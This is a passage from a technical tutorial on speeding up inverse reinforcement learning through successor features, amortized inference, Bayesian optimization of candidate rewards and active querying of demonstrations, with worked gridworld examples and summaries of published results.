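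With ten features and 50 stored policies, scoring a candidate on the 144-state grid takes 288,000 multiplications. Value iteration takes 11 million, but an average PolicyWalk proposal takes only about 0.3 million, so storing policies offers little advantage over PolicyWalk. It helps more when each planning call is a ten-minute reinforcement learning run. Fifty runs take about eight hours, and scoring each later candidate takes a fraction of a second.

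### Reward compatibility

A library can also rule out candidates. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure how badly a reward fits an expert by

$$\bar{C}(R) = J^*(R) - J^E(R)$$

where J\* is the best expected total under R and J^E is the expert's. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a non-compatibility of 0.01. If the muffin is instead worth 0, the non-compatibility is 1. A strict test of optimality rejects both rewards and treats them as equally wrong.

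The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment once, without a reward, and stores the trajectories. For each candidate reward, it averages that reward over the demonstrations to estimate J^E, plans with the stored data to estimate J\*, and accepts the candidate if the difference between the two estimates is below a threshold. It saves environment steps because it reuses this data for every candidate, but each candidate still needs its own planning call. Its bound on the number of exploration episodes grows roughly with the square of the number of states, or with the square of the number of features if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features.

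Successor features can remove some of these planning calls. No stored policy can have a higher return than J\*, so the best stored policy's return minus the expert's is a lower bound on the non-compatibility. From cell 1 of the corridor, an expert who always steps right has feature totals of (1, 8.1). If a candidate gives reward only in cell 1, "always step left" earns 10 and the expert earns 1. The non-compatibility is therefore at least 9, and the program can reject the candidate without planning.

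The candidate rewards must be on a common scale for this test, because halving a reward halves its non-compatibility. The all-zero reward always has a non-compatibility of 0.

### Matching the expert's feature totals

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use successor features to imitate an expert without testing candidates one by one. If the weight vector has length at most B, the learner's total falls short of the expert's by at most B times the distance between their feature totals. A learner that matches those totals therefore does as well as the expert under every reward in the class. Successor feature matching (SFM) works as follows:

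1. Add up the discounted features along the demonstrations to estimate the expert's totals, ψᴱ.
2. Run the current policy and update a network that estimates its successor features.
3. Set w to ψᴱ minus the policy's own totals. This is the direction in which the expert is furthest ahead.
4. Improve the policy slightly for the reward φᵀw. The network from step 2 already supplies the action values.
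5. Update the features and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the expert's totals in the corridor are (1, 8.1) and the learner always steps left from cell 1, which gives totals of (10, 0). Then w is (−9, 8.1), which penalises cell 1 and rewards cell 3.

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration per task and a million training steps. SFM was given only the expert's states, but its average return was 16% higher than those of the competing methods, which included behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, two methods that were also given the expert's actions. Features trained to predict the next state worked best. With a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, SFM did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

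SFM replaces the two loops with one reinforcement learning run, which took about 2.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Each new expert requires another run. SFM is also a poor choice for someone who wants the reward itself, because w shrinks to zero as the learner approaches the expert.

### Learning features from earlier tasks

BASIS, which Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) describe in *Basis for Intentions*, returns a reward. It first uses reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. All tasks share the features φ and one network for ψ, but each has its own weights w. Training makes φᵀw match the observed rewards, makes ψᵀw satisfy a soft Bellman equation, and keeps ψ consistent with the discounted sum of φ.

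For a new expert, BASIS starts from the average of the earlier weights. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrations likely under Boltzmann choice, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. It has to adjust ψ because the new expert's policy may differ from all the earlier ones. The features φ stay fixed, and φᵀw is the inferred reward.

In a fruit-picking gridworld, BASIS trained on three tasks, each with one colour of fruit. The new expert wanted 80% red fruit and 20% orange. In two driving simulators, a highway and a roundabout, the new expert combined preferences such as speed and following distance in a way the training tasks had not. The highway version used ten training tasks. The baselines were IQ-Learn, another method based on action values, and a version of BASIS that learned its features from demonstrations of earlier tasks.

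BASIS beat the best results of all three baselines with about a third of the demonstrations. In fruit-picking, its reward estimates after 100 demonstrations were more accurate than the baselines' after 1,000, but even after 10,000 its policy fell 15 short of the expert's total of 40. Without pre-training, BASIS still matched or beat the baselines in fruit-picking and on the highway, but it did poorly on the roundabout. How much the earlier tasks help depends on the environment, and Abdulhai and colleagues note that someone has to design training tasks relevant to the expert.

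### One network for a whole class of rewards

A network can also take the reward weights as an input, z. It estimates the successor features ψ(s, a, z) of a policy π_z, which takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz. Training on many values of z gives an approximately optimal policy for each weight vector, so planning for a new one requires only a pass through the network. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, call an agent with this ability a behavioural foundation model.

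Forward-backward representations learn the features too. Let M(s′ | s, a) be the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ under π_z, and let ρ(s′) be the frequency of s′ in the training data. The program trains two networks, F and B, so that

$$M(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Multiplying both sides by a reward r(s′) and adding over all states gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, where z_r = E_ρ[B(s) r(s)]. To plan for a new reward, the program averages B(s) r(s) over stored states to get z_r, then sets the network's input z to z_r.

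To imitate a demonstrator, the program searches for the z whose policy best reproduces the demonstrated actions. According to *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026), this search takes seconds to minutes. The fitted z also implies a reward, limited to what the features can express.

A model often contains a better policy for a known reward than the one it returns. Sikchi and colleagues tested four models on 64 tasks. Searching over z for a few tens of episodes, while leaving the policy network unchanged, raised performance by 10–40%. The corridor illustrates one reason. Suppose the reward is 1 in cell 2 and the two features again mark cells 1 and 3. Linear regression returns weights of (0, 0) because neither feature marks cell 2. A search that measures returns can find the weights (−1, −1), which give the true reward minus a constant and so produce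 the right behaviour.

The training data has to cover the environment well. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) found that standard forward-backward training did poorly on datasets with a few near-optimal examples of specific tasks. Its modified training method matched agents that were each trained on a single task with full access to that task's reward.

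The environment also has to stay the same. If next-state probabilities change by up to 1% for every state and action, the distribution of visited states can shift by up to γ × 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 19% at γ = 0.95. Agrawal and colleagues keep the trained model and choose a z that does well even when such a shift puts the most weight on the states where it performs worst. This method consistently beat ordinary fitting in three simulated environments with altered dynamics.

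### Amortized inference

Amortized inference trains a network to do the inference itself. In its full form, it has four steps:

1. Draw a reward from the prior.
2. Plan for it and simulate demonstrations with the behaviour model.
3. Repeat many times, and train a network to predict the distribution of rewards from the demonstrations.
4. Give the network the real demonstrations and read off the posterior in one pass.

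The earlier corridor example had three equally likely candidates: a reward at cell 3, a reward at cell 1 or no reward. Suppose a program repeatedly draws one of these candidates at random and simulates one step from each cell. Among the simulations in which every step goes right, about 75% will come from the reward at cell 3. A network trained to predict the candidate from these steps learns this percentage, which is the posterior probability that Bayes' theorem gave.

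Many methods amortize only part of the work. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) study people who aim at a target whose distance they perceive imprecisely. They train a network to give the best action for any combination of perceptual noise, prior beliefs and costs. The training loss is the person's expected cost, so training doesn't require solved example problems. A standard sampler then infers the person's parameters, using the network instead of an optimiser to find the best action.

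Training the network took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for 60 trials took 10 seconds. If a numerical optimiser needed a millisecond per decision, evaluating 60 decisions for each sample would take at least 20 minutes, so training the network would save time even on the first dataset. On 100 simulated datasets, its parameter estimates were as accurate as those from an exact formula. Faster inference does not remove ambiguity, because someone who throws short may either expect near targets or dislike overshooting. In simulations, Straub and colleagues could separate these two explanations by varying how clearly the person saw the target.

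Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store the simulations themselves. Their method, KD-BIRL, plans for a set of known rewards R_j and records steps (s_j, a_j) from each policy. It then estimates the likelihood of any other reward from its neighbours:

$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}$$

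The kernels K and K′ are large for similar inputs and small for different ones. Suppose three stored agents have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for cell 3, each agent contributes the same number of steps, and the candidate reward is 0.6. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.25, the agents get weights of 4%, 73% and 22%, respectively. The candidate's predicted behaviour is the weighted average of theirs, so the sampler never calls a planner.

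KD-BIRL estimates how often an agent visits a state as well as what it does there, so the simulated agents should start where the expert starts. On a 2 × 2 grid, its posterior was comparable to that of Ramachandran and Amir's method. On a 5 × 5 grid with a separate reward for each cell, some estimates were clearly wrong. Covering that grid's 25 parameters with even two values each would take 33.6 million stored rewards, while three features with ten values each take only 1,000. Mandyam and colleagues used three learned features in a simulation of sepsis treatment. With fewer than 1,000 expert steps, their rewards led to much better policies than AVRIL's.

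*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses "amortized" in a narrower sense. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of any state and action, so MAVRL doesn't have to fit a separate distribution for each pair. It extends AVRIL to combinations of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It learns the reward and the action values together without a planner, but it must be retrained for each new dataset.

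On three gridworlds, this training took 4.5 to 4.9 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for Markov chain Monte Carlo. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, it took 46.5 seconds. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL's policies scored 95 to 100 on the gridworlds, where 100 is roughly optimal. On LunarLander they scored 93.5, while policies learned from demonstrations alone scored 115.7. All the feedback was simulated. MAVRL keeps AVRIL's single estimate of the action values, so its uncertainty may be too narrow in the same way. The comparison with Monte Carlo covers only policy scores and running time, which would not show whether the uncertainty is too narrow.

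### How many inferences repay the advance cost

Advance computation saves time overall once the number of uses exceeds

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{advance}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}} - C_{\text{reuse}}}$$

where C_ordinary is the cost of one use without the advance work and C_reuse is the cost of one use with it. The table applies this to the earlier estimates. The second row assumes an hour of network training, and the third assumes an ordinary search with 200 planning calls. The last three rows treat the cost of reuse as negligible.

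| Advance computation | Its cost | Ordinary cost | Repaid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 stored policies, 144-state grid | 50 planning calls | 1 planning call per candidate | about 51 candidates |
| Network trained on 100,000 simulated rewards, same grid | 78 minutes | 5 minutes per expert (PolicyWalk) | 16 experts |
| 1,000 stored policies, ten-minute simulator runs | 7 days | 33 hours per expert | 5 experts |
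| Forward-backward model | about 14 hours | 2.5 hours per expert (SFM) | 6 experts |

The policy library can save as much time as it takes to build within one search, while the other three need several experts to do so. The 14 hours in the last row is the pre-training time that Agrawal and colleagues report for a Quadro P5000. That processor is much slower than the A100 used for SFM, so the model would make up its pre-training time sooner on equal hardware. But the figure excludes the time needed to collect the exploratory data.

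If the environment's dynamics change after the program has inferred rewards for three experts, it may have to repeat the advance computation before the first round has saved as much computation as it took. Networks trained on simulated demonstrations also depend on the assumed β, unless the simulations vary β and the network infers it too.

### Detecting rewards and data outside the training range

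If the true reward lies outside the span of the features, no choice of weights can express it. Suppose the only feature marks cell 1 and the expert likes cell 3. A negative weight explains why the expert leaves cell 1. In cell 3, both actions have the same value, so the fitted model gives each a probability of 0.5 even though the expert steps right every time. More demonstrations and a higher β don't help. Checking held-out likelihood state by state can reveal where the model predicts no better than chance although the expert acts consistently, even when the overall average looks good.

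The program can also check the features before any demonstrations arrive, by regressing a few plausible hand-written rewards on them and a constant. A large remaining error suggests that the features are missing something, though part of the error may come from harmless shaping.

An amortized network gives an answer even for demonstrations unlike anything in its training set. Testing it on new simulations shows whether its 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time. This test can detect poor training, but not differences between real and simulated people. To check for those, the program should simulate behaviour from the inferred rewards and compare it with the real demonstrations, for example in path length and time spent in each area.

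In KD-BIRL, a very small denominator in the formula indicates that a candidate reward is far outside the stored range. In the example with stored rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the denominator falls from about 1.3 at a candidate of 0.6 to about 10⁻¹⁴ at 3. The agent with reward 1 is by far the nearest to a candidate of 3, so that candidate gets almost exactly the agent's predicted behaviour. Every candidate well above 1 therefore has the same likelihood, and only the prior distinguishes between them.

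The results of any of these methods can be compared directly with those of ordinary inference, run with full planning on one or two experts. In the simulator example, ordinary inference takes 33 hours per expert, a fifth of the time spent on the stored policies.

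## Choosing which rewards to test with Bayesian optimization

With only one expert and a simulator that takes ten minutes per planning call, computation done in advance is unlikely to save more computation than it uses. If there is time for only 50 or 100 tests, most of the reduction has to come from choosing the candidate rewards well. Bayesian optimization fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test. Engineers use this method to tune machine learning models and to design molecules.

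Each test is a planning call for one candidate, scored by the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations (lower is better).

### Predicting the result of an untested reward

The statistical model, called a surrogate, is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the results at any set of candidates as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on how similar the candidates are. A common measure of similarity is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

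$$k(\theta,\theta') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\theta-\theta'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where θ holds the reward's parameters and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Given earlier results y, the prediction for an untested candidate has mean and variance

$$\mu(\theta) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(y - m), \qquad \sigma^2(\theta) = v\,(1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k})$$

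Here m and v are the mean and variance before any tests, K holds the correlations among the tested candidates, and **k** holds their correlations with the new one. If the tests are noisy, the noise adds to the diagonal of K.

An acquisition function then scores how useful each possible test would be. Expected improvement, the most common one, is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting failures to beat it as zero:

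$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta) = (y_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal.

Suppose a reward has one parameter, ℓ = 1, and before any tests the negative log-likelihood has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A test at θ = 0 gives 11 and a test at θ = 2 gives 9. The surrogate then predicts:

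| Candidate θ | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 8.97 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 9.31 | 1.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 9.99 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The candidate at 2.2 has the best prediction, but it is so close to a tested point that it is unlikely to be much better than that point. The tests have almost no effect on the prediction for the candidate at 5. The candidate at 3 has a fairly good prediction and plenty of uncertainty, so the program chooses it from these three to test next, adds the result to y and repeats the calculation.

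### Distant parameters with identical behaviour

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, first tried this method with standard kernels and got poor results. One of their test problems is a 6 × 6 gridworld in which the agent collects coins. The reward in a cell with ψ coins is

$$R_\theta = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\theta_1(\psi - \theta_0)}} + \theta_2$$

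The parameter θ₂ adds a constant to the reward at every step, which doesn't change the behaviour. With ℓ = 1, however, the RBF kernel assigns a correlation of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, to two rewards that differ only by 4 in θ₂. Testing one therefore barely changes the surrogate's prediction for the other, so the search may run a second planning call whose result could have been predicted from the first. After 30 tests, the RBF kernel and the Matérn kernel, another standard choice, both gave poor estimates of how the likelihood varies with the parameters.

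Giving each parameter its own lengthscale could solve this problem, because a very long lengthscale for θ₂ removes its effect on the surrogate. But equivalent rewards don't always differ in only one parameter. In a road network that Balakrishnan and colleagues also studied, any reward with the right balance between travel time and left turns explained the trips. These rewards form a diagonal band, along which both parameters change.

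Standard kernels can still work with more tests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) used an RBF kernel to infer how much an agent dislikes different kinds of terrain. The only data were each trip's starting point and number of steps. With 200 tests for two parameters and 600 for three, the estimates were about as accurate with an approximate likelihood as with the exact one. But 600 tests would also be enough for a grid search with eight values for each of the three parameters.

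### Comparing a demonstration with random trajectories

Balakrishnan and colleagues' method, BO-IRL, replaces the distance between parameters with a distance between their effects on a fixed set of trajectories. For a demonstration τ, the program simulates M random trajectories with the same starting state and the same length. It then computes

$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

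where R_θ(τ) is the discounted total reward along a trajectory. With M = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for a choice between the demonstration and one random trajectory.

Suppose a candidate reward gives the demonstration a return of 3 and two random trajectories returns of 1 and 2. Then

$$\rho = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1 + e^2} = \frac{20.09}{20.09 + 2.72 + 7.39} = 0.665$$

This calculation needs no planner, and the same random trajectories serve for every candidate. With K demonstrations, each reward becomes a point with K coordinates, and an ordinary RBF kernel compares these points. The full method works as follows:

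1. Choose K demonstrations and simulate M random trajectories for each.
2. Plan for a few starting rewards and compute the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under each.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to these results, using the projected points to measure similarity.
4. Find the reward with the highest expected improvement, plan for it and record its result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

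BO-IRL uses the projection's random trajectories only to judge which rewards should have similar likelihoods. It still runs the planner to calculate each likelihood, because a handful of random trajectories would give a very poor estimate of the maximum entropy model's normalising constant.

### Which equivalent rewards coincide

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the projection unchanged, because all the trajectories have the same length and their returns rise by the same amount. If that amount is 5, the returns become 8, 6 and 7, a factor of e⁵ cancels from the fraction, and ρ is still 0.665.

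Potential-based shaping cancels too, except for a term that depends on the last state. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that this term vanishes as trajectories become long, or if they all end in the same state. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the shaping that turned a reward for being in cell 3 into a penalty for stepping left can change the difference between two returns by up to 0.39 after 15 steps, but by only 0.01 after 50.

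Doubling the reward does move the point. The returns become 6, 2 and 4, and

$$\rho = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^2 + e^4} = 0.867$$

An agent that always acts optimally behaves the same way under a reward and its double. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that the projection maps all policy-invariant rewards to one point if the maximum entropy model holds. This claim is false if "policy-invariant" means having the same optimal policies. Under the maximum entropy model with a fixed level of randomness, doubling the reward makes the expert more reliable, so the model predicts different behaviour for the two rewards and they should be separate points. Doubling doesn't contradict the claim if "policy-invariant" means leading to the same behaviour under that model. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction, since the set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies is larger than the set that preserve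 Boltzmann-rational ones.

The difference matters when the planner returns a nearly deterministic policy. One BO-IRL experiment uses a reward that is zero near a target and a penalty everywhere else. Penalties of −0.5 and −1 give the same optimal policies, but the projection treats them as different rewards, with values of 0.665 and 0.867. This wastes fewer tests than the original problem, because the two values are fairly close and the kernel may give them a high correlation.

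Uncertain outcomes cause another mismatch. Suppose an action leads to one of two cells with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for each cell produces the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour as one that gives 2 for one cell and 0 for the other. But the two functions give a recorded trajectory through either cell different returns, so the projection separates them.

The surrogate can also make the opposite error and predict the same likelihood for two rewards whose likelihoods are very different. If none of the sampled trajectories visits a cell, a large reward there leaves ρ unchanged, although the planner may send the agent to it. This error was probably not a problem in the coin gridworld, because the reward depends only on the number of coins and the samples cover the grid well. The 10 demonstrations and the 5 random trajectories for each, at 15 steps per trajectory, contain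 900 steps on only 36 cells. A reward with a separate parameter for every state in a large environment would need far more random trajectories.

### Success rates and iteration counts

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared BO-IRL with Bayesian IRL, adversarial IRL (AIRL) and guided cost learning. A run succeeded if the policy from its learned reward earned as much true reward as the expert. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of iterations needed to match the expert.

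| Method | Coin gridworld | Road network | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL, projected kernel | 70%, 16.0 | 100%, 2.0 | 80%, 51.4 |
| BO, plain RBF kernel | 50%, 30.0 | 80%, 9.5 | 20%, 28.0 |
| BO, plain Matérn kernel | 60%, 22.2 | 100%, 5.6 | 20%, 56 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80%, 630.5 | 80%, 98 | not run |
| AIRL | 70%, 70.4 | 100%, 80 | 80%, 90.0 |
| Guided cost learning | 40%, 277.5 | 80%, 375 | 0%, none |

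The plain RBF kernel would rank first in the maze on iteration counts alone, because the average leaves out runs that never reach the expert's level. If only success rates were compared, Bayesian IRL would rank first on the gridworld, although it took about 40 times as many iterations as BO-IRL. The two measures can be combined by assuming that a failed run uses 100 tests and the user then starts again. The expected number of tests per success on the gridworld is then 59 for the projected kernel, 89 for Matérn and 130 for RBF. In the maze, the numbers are 76, 456 and 428. Bayesian IRL would need 630 tests on the gridworld even if its failed runs were not counted.

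These averages are rough. The gridworld count for BO-IRL is 16.0 ± 15.6, and the success rates seem to come from about ten runs, so the difference between 70% and 80% may be a single run. The paper's appendix also describes Matérn as better than the projected kernel in the maze, which contradicts the published table.

The amount of computation in an iteration also differs between methods. Each iteration of BO-IRL or Bayesian IRL includes a full planning call, while AIRL and guided cost learning only update a policy network. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that AIRL and guided cost learning take less computing time. AIRL matched BO-IRL's success rate on all three problems, so it may be the better choice for someone who needs only one reward. BO-IRL has the advantage that it also finds other rewards that fit the demonstrations.

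The road network has 20,199 states, which makes each planning call slow, but its reward has only three unknown weights. With artificial demonstrations, two tests were enough on average, even though each search started from rewards that fit badly, so a large part of the parameter space probably fits well. On 54 real trips, for which the true reward is unknown, BO-IRL found a good fit within a few iterations, but the projected kernel gave a slightly worse fit than the plain kernels.

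BO-IRL found several separate regions of good rewards on the gridworld and the road network, while Bayesian IRL gave high probability only to rewards near the true one. Some of BO-IRL's rewards fit the demonstrations better than the true reward did. Bayesian IRL had a uniform prior, so its random walk should have visited these regions too if it had converged.

The surrogate predicts how well each reward fits. To get a posterior from it, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski run a random walk on the surrogate, which requires no further planning. When they used only the surrogate's mean, the posterior was often unrealistically narrow. They got better results by drawing a complete surface from the Gaussian process at each step and comparing the current and proposed rewards on that surface, so the posterior reflects the uncertainty about untested rewards.

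### When a better fit gave worse behaviour

In the Fetch-Reach task, a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a target. The reward has two unknown parameters, a distance threshold and a penalty for exceeding it. BO-IRL reached higher success rates with the projected kernel than with plain kernels, but its success rate with the projected kernel fell in later iterations while the likelihood kept improving.

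At iteration 11, the best reward had a small threshold, so the gripper had to come close to the target. At iteration 90, the best reward had a large threshold and a better likelihood. An arm trained on that reward can stop well short of the target without a penalty. This reward is hard to rule out from the demonstrations, because an arm that reaches the target also satisfies the looser condition. In the maze, the search similarly came close to the true target position at iteration 4, then moved to rewards that fit better but placed the target further from its true position.

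Noise may have contributed. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained the Fetch-Reach policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose results vary from run to run, so they averaged three runs per candidate. This reduces the random error by a factor of only 1.7. If 100 candidates fit equally well, the lowest measured value will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average by chance. A longer search tests more candidates, which makes it more likely that one gets a very low value by chance.

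A safer rule is therefore to keep every reward whose fit is within the noise of the best and choose among them by a separate measure, such as success on the task, instead of automatically returning the one with the best likelihood. Each candidate's policy has already been trained, so measuring its success takes only a few extra episodes. Instead of continuing until the likelihood stops improving, the search can stop when success has not improved for, say, 20 tests, and return the earlier reward. In Fetch-Reach, 11 iterations take 33 PPO runs and 90 take 270. At ten minutes per run, that is 5.5 hours and 45 hours.

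The final reward then needs a fresh evaluation, because the search used the success measure to choose it. If there is no success measure, held-out demonstrations can reveal that a reward fit the original demonstrations only by chance, but they may not rule out the large threshold, which is also consistent with them. In that case, the user should keep all the rewards that fit well and collect demonstrations that distinguish between them.

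### Few parameters and slow tests

All the BO-IRL experiments inferred only two or three parameters. They used budgets of 100 tests on the gridworld and 50 on the road network. The projection fixes the number of coordinates that the kernel compares, but the program must still search the original parameter space for the highest expected improvement.

When planning results are noisy, running the planner three times per candidate leaves time for only a third as many candidates. Another option is to run it once per candidate and use the Gaussian process to average the noise over similar rewards. The program should then compute expected improvement relative to the lowest predicted mean among the tested candidates, because the lowest raw result may be low only because of noise.

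The choice of each test also depends on the results of earlier ones, so you can't simply divide the tests among a hundred machines as you can in grid search. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski got around this by choosing rewards in batches of 10 or 50. For a model of how people search computer menus, they tested 1,000 parameter settings, each of which needed 5 million simulated training sessions.

Fitting the surrogate to N tests takes about N³/3 multiplications with the standard calculation. At a billion multiplications per second, this is 0.3 milliseconds for 100 tests, a third of a second for 1,000 and 44 minutes for 20,000. Choosing the lengthscale requires repeating the calculation many times. The fitting time doesn't matter much for a few hundred tests that take ten minutes each. On the 144-state grid, however, planning from scratch takes 11 milliseconds, and a single fit to about 320 tests takes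 just as long. Bayesian optimization therefore adds little unless planning is slow.

### Recent work with many parameters

Basic versions of Bayesian optimization can do worse than random search with more than ten parameters, as Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. Points tend to lie farther apart as the number of parameters grows, so their correlation falls. In a cube with sides of length 1 and ℓ = 1, two points at the average squared distance have a correlation of 0.78 with three parameters. With 100 parameters the correlation is 0.0002, and the surrogate treats almost every test as unrelated to the others. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many of the failures to starting values where the slope used to fit the surrogate is almost zero.

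Making the lengthscales grow with the square root of the number of parameters largely fixes this. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, giving most methods 1,000 tests per run. It found no compelling evidence that more complicated surrogates beat a standard Gaussian process with this adjustment. For much longer searches, fitting the surrogate to only the last 100 results kept its computation constant and was competitive with a specialised method on problems with about 20,000 tests. The linear surrogate in the 2025 work is another option, since its computation grows only in proportion to the number of tests.

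These results raise the number of parameters a search can handle, but none of the BO-Arena problems involves inferring a reward from demonstrations. A thousand ten-minute tests take a week. The methods also search for one good point, whereas reward inference must determine how many different rewards fit the demonstrations. A thousand tests can't map all the good regions of a 60-parameter space.

The surrogate also cannot be relied on to discover equivalent rewards by itself. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) shows that the data affect the fitted lengthscales only through the distances between pairs of tested points. Ten tests give 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, some combinations of lengthscales cannot be told apart. A single shared lengthscale often worked better than a separate one for each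 parameter, except when the parameters differed strongly and there was enough data to show it. A surrogate for rewards therefore still benefits from a built-in projection.

Other recent work uses Bayesian optimization to design rewards instead of inferring them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have a language model write the terms of a reward and use Bayesian optimization to set the weights. Their method averaged 32 to 58 training runs per task across three groups of robot tasks, compared with 69 to 99 for Eureka, in which the language model also chooses the weights. With equal numbers of runs, their method raised the success rate on one group from 45% to 79%. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) tunes a reward for car parking in a similar way, and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tunes how a language model's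 reward is spread over the words of its answer.

These methods score a reward by the performance it produces, so a reward like the Fetch-Reach one with the large threshold would score badly. But they need a measure of success from the start, and someone trying to infer an unknown reward often doesn't have one.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimises the terms of a reward independently. With ten values per term, searching six terms this way would take 60 tests, instead of the million needed for a full grid search. This works best when the terms don't interact. On the road network, the right penalty for left turns depends on the weight given to travel time, so optimising the terms independently could find one point on the band of good rewards but would miss the rest.

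## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

Active IRL chooses the next demonstration, whereas Bayesian optimization chooses the next reward to test while the demonstrations stay fixed. In active IRL, the program infers a posterior over rewards from the data so far, picks a situation for the expert to act in, and updates the posterior with the new demonstration. This can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but it usually takes more computation.

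### Asking where the expert's action is least certain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea. Every reward sampled from the posterior gives a probability for each action in a state. Their program sorts these probabilities into K bins of equal width and computes

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k} \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k)$$

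where |A| is the number of actions and μ is the share of sampled rewards for which the probability of action a falls in bin k. It then asks the expert what to do in the state with the highest value.

In one test, the states were 21 positions from −1 to 1, and the reward peaked at 0.15. The first demonstration covered only the three positions at each end. The program then requested demonstrations at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak much as a bisection search would.

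The saving depends on how the states' rewards are related. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the method needed about a third as many samples as choosing questions at random. On a 10 × 10 grid with a separate reward for every cell, it had no clear advantage, because an answer in one cell gives little information about the others.

Uncertainty about actions can also be a poor guide to what the apprentice, the agent that will act on the inferred reward, still needs to learn. Suppose β = 1 and there are two states with two actions each. In the first state, "left" is better by either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, so the expert takes it with probability 0.62 or 0.88. With ten bins, these probabilities fall in different bins, and the entropy is 1 bit. In the second state, one action is better by 2, and there is an 80% posterior probability that it is "left". The entropy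 there is 0.72 bits. The program therefore asks for a demonstration in the first state, even though the apprentice already knows to choose "left" there.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, point out two more problems: the apprentice may rarely reach the uncertain state, and a mistake there may do little harm. They instead score a question by its expected value gain, which is how much the answer should raise the apprentice's long-term reward. On a 21 × 21 grid with γ = 0.2, where only states near the start matter much, the method of Lopes and colleagues did no better than random questions. With γ = 0.99, it was ahead of random questions by the fourth question. Expected value gain picks the best single question, but repeatedly choosing questions this way does not always produce the best series.

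### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much a demonstration should reduce uncertainty about the reward. For a demonstration τ that starts in state s₀, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0) = H(R \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[H(R \mid D,\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0, D)\big]$$

where H is the entropy of the posterior. To use the first expression, the program imagines each possible demonstration, updates the posterior and measures the remaining entropy. The second expression gives the same number from the probabilities of the demonstrations alone.

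In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, suppose the two candidates, a reward at cell 3 and a reward at cell 1, are equally likely. The program can ask for a one-step demonstration from cell 1 or from cell 2.

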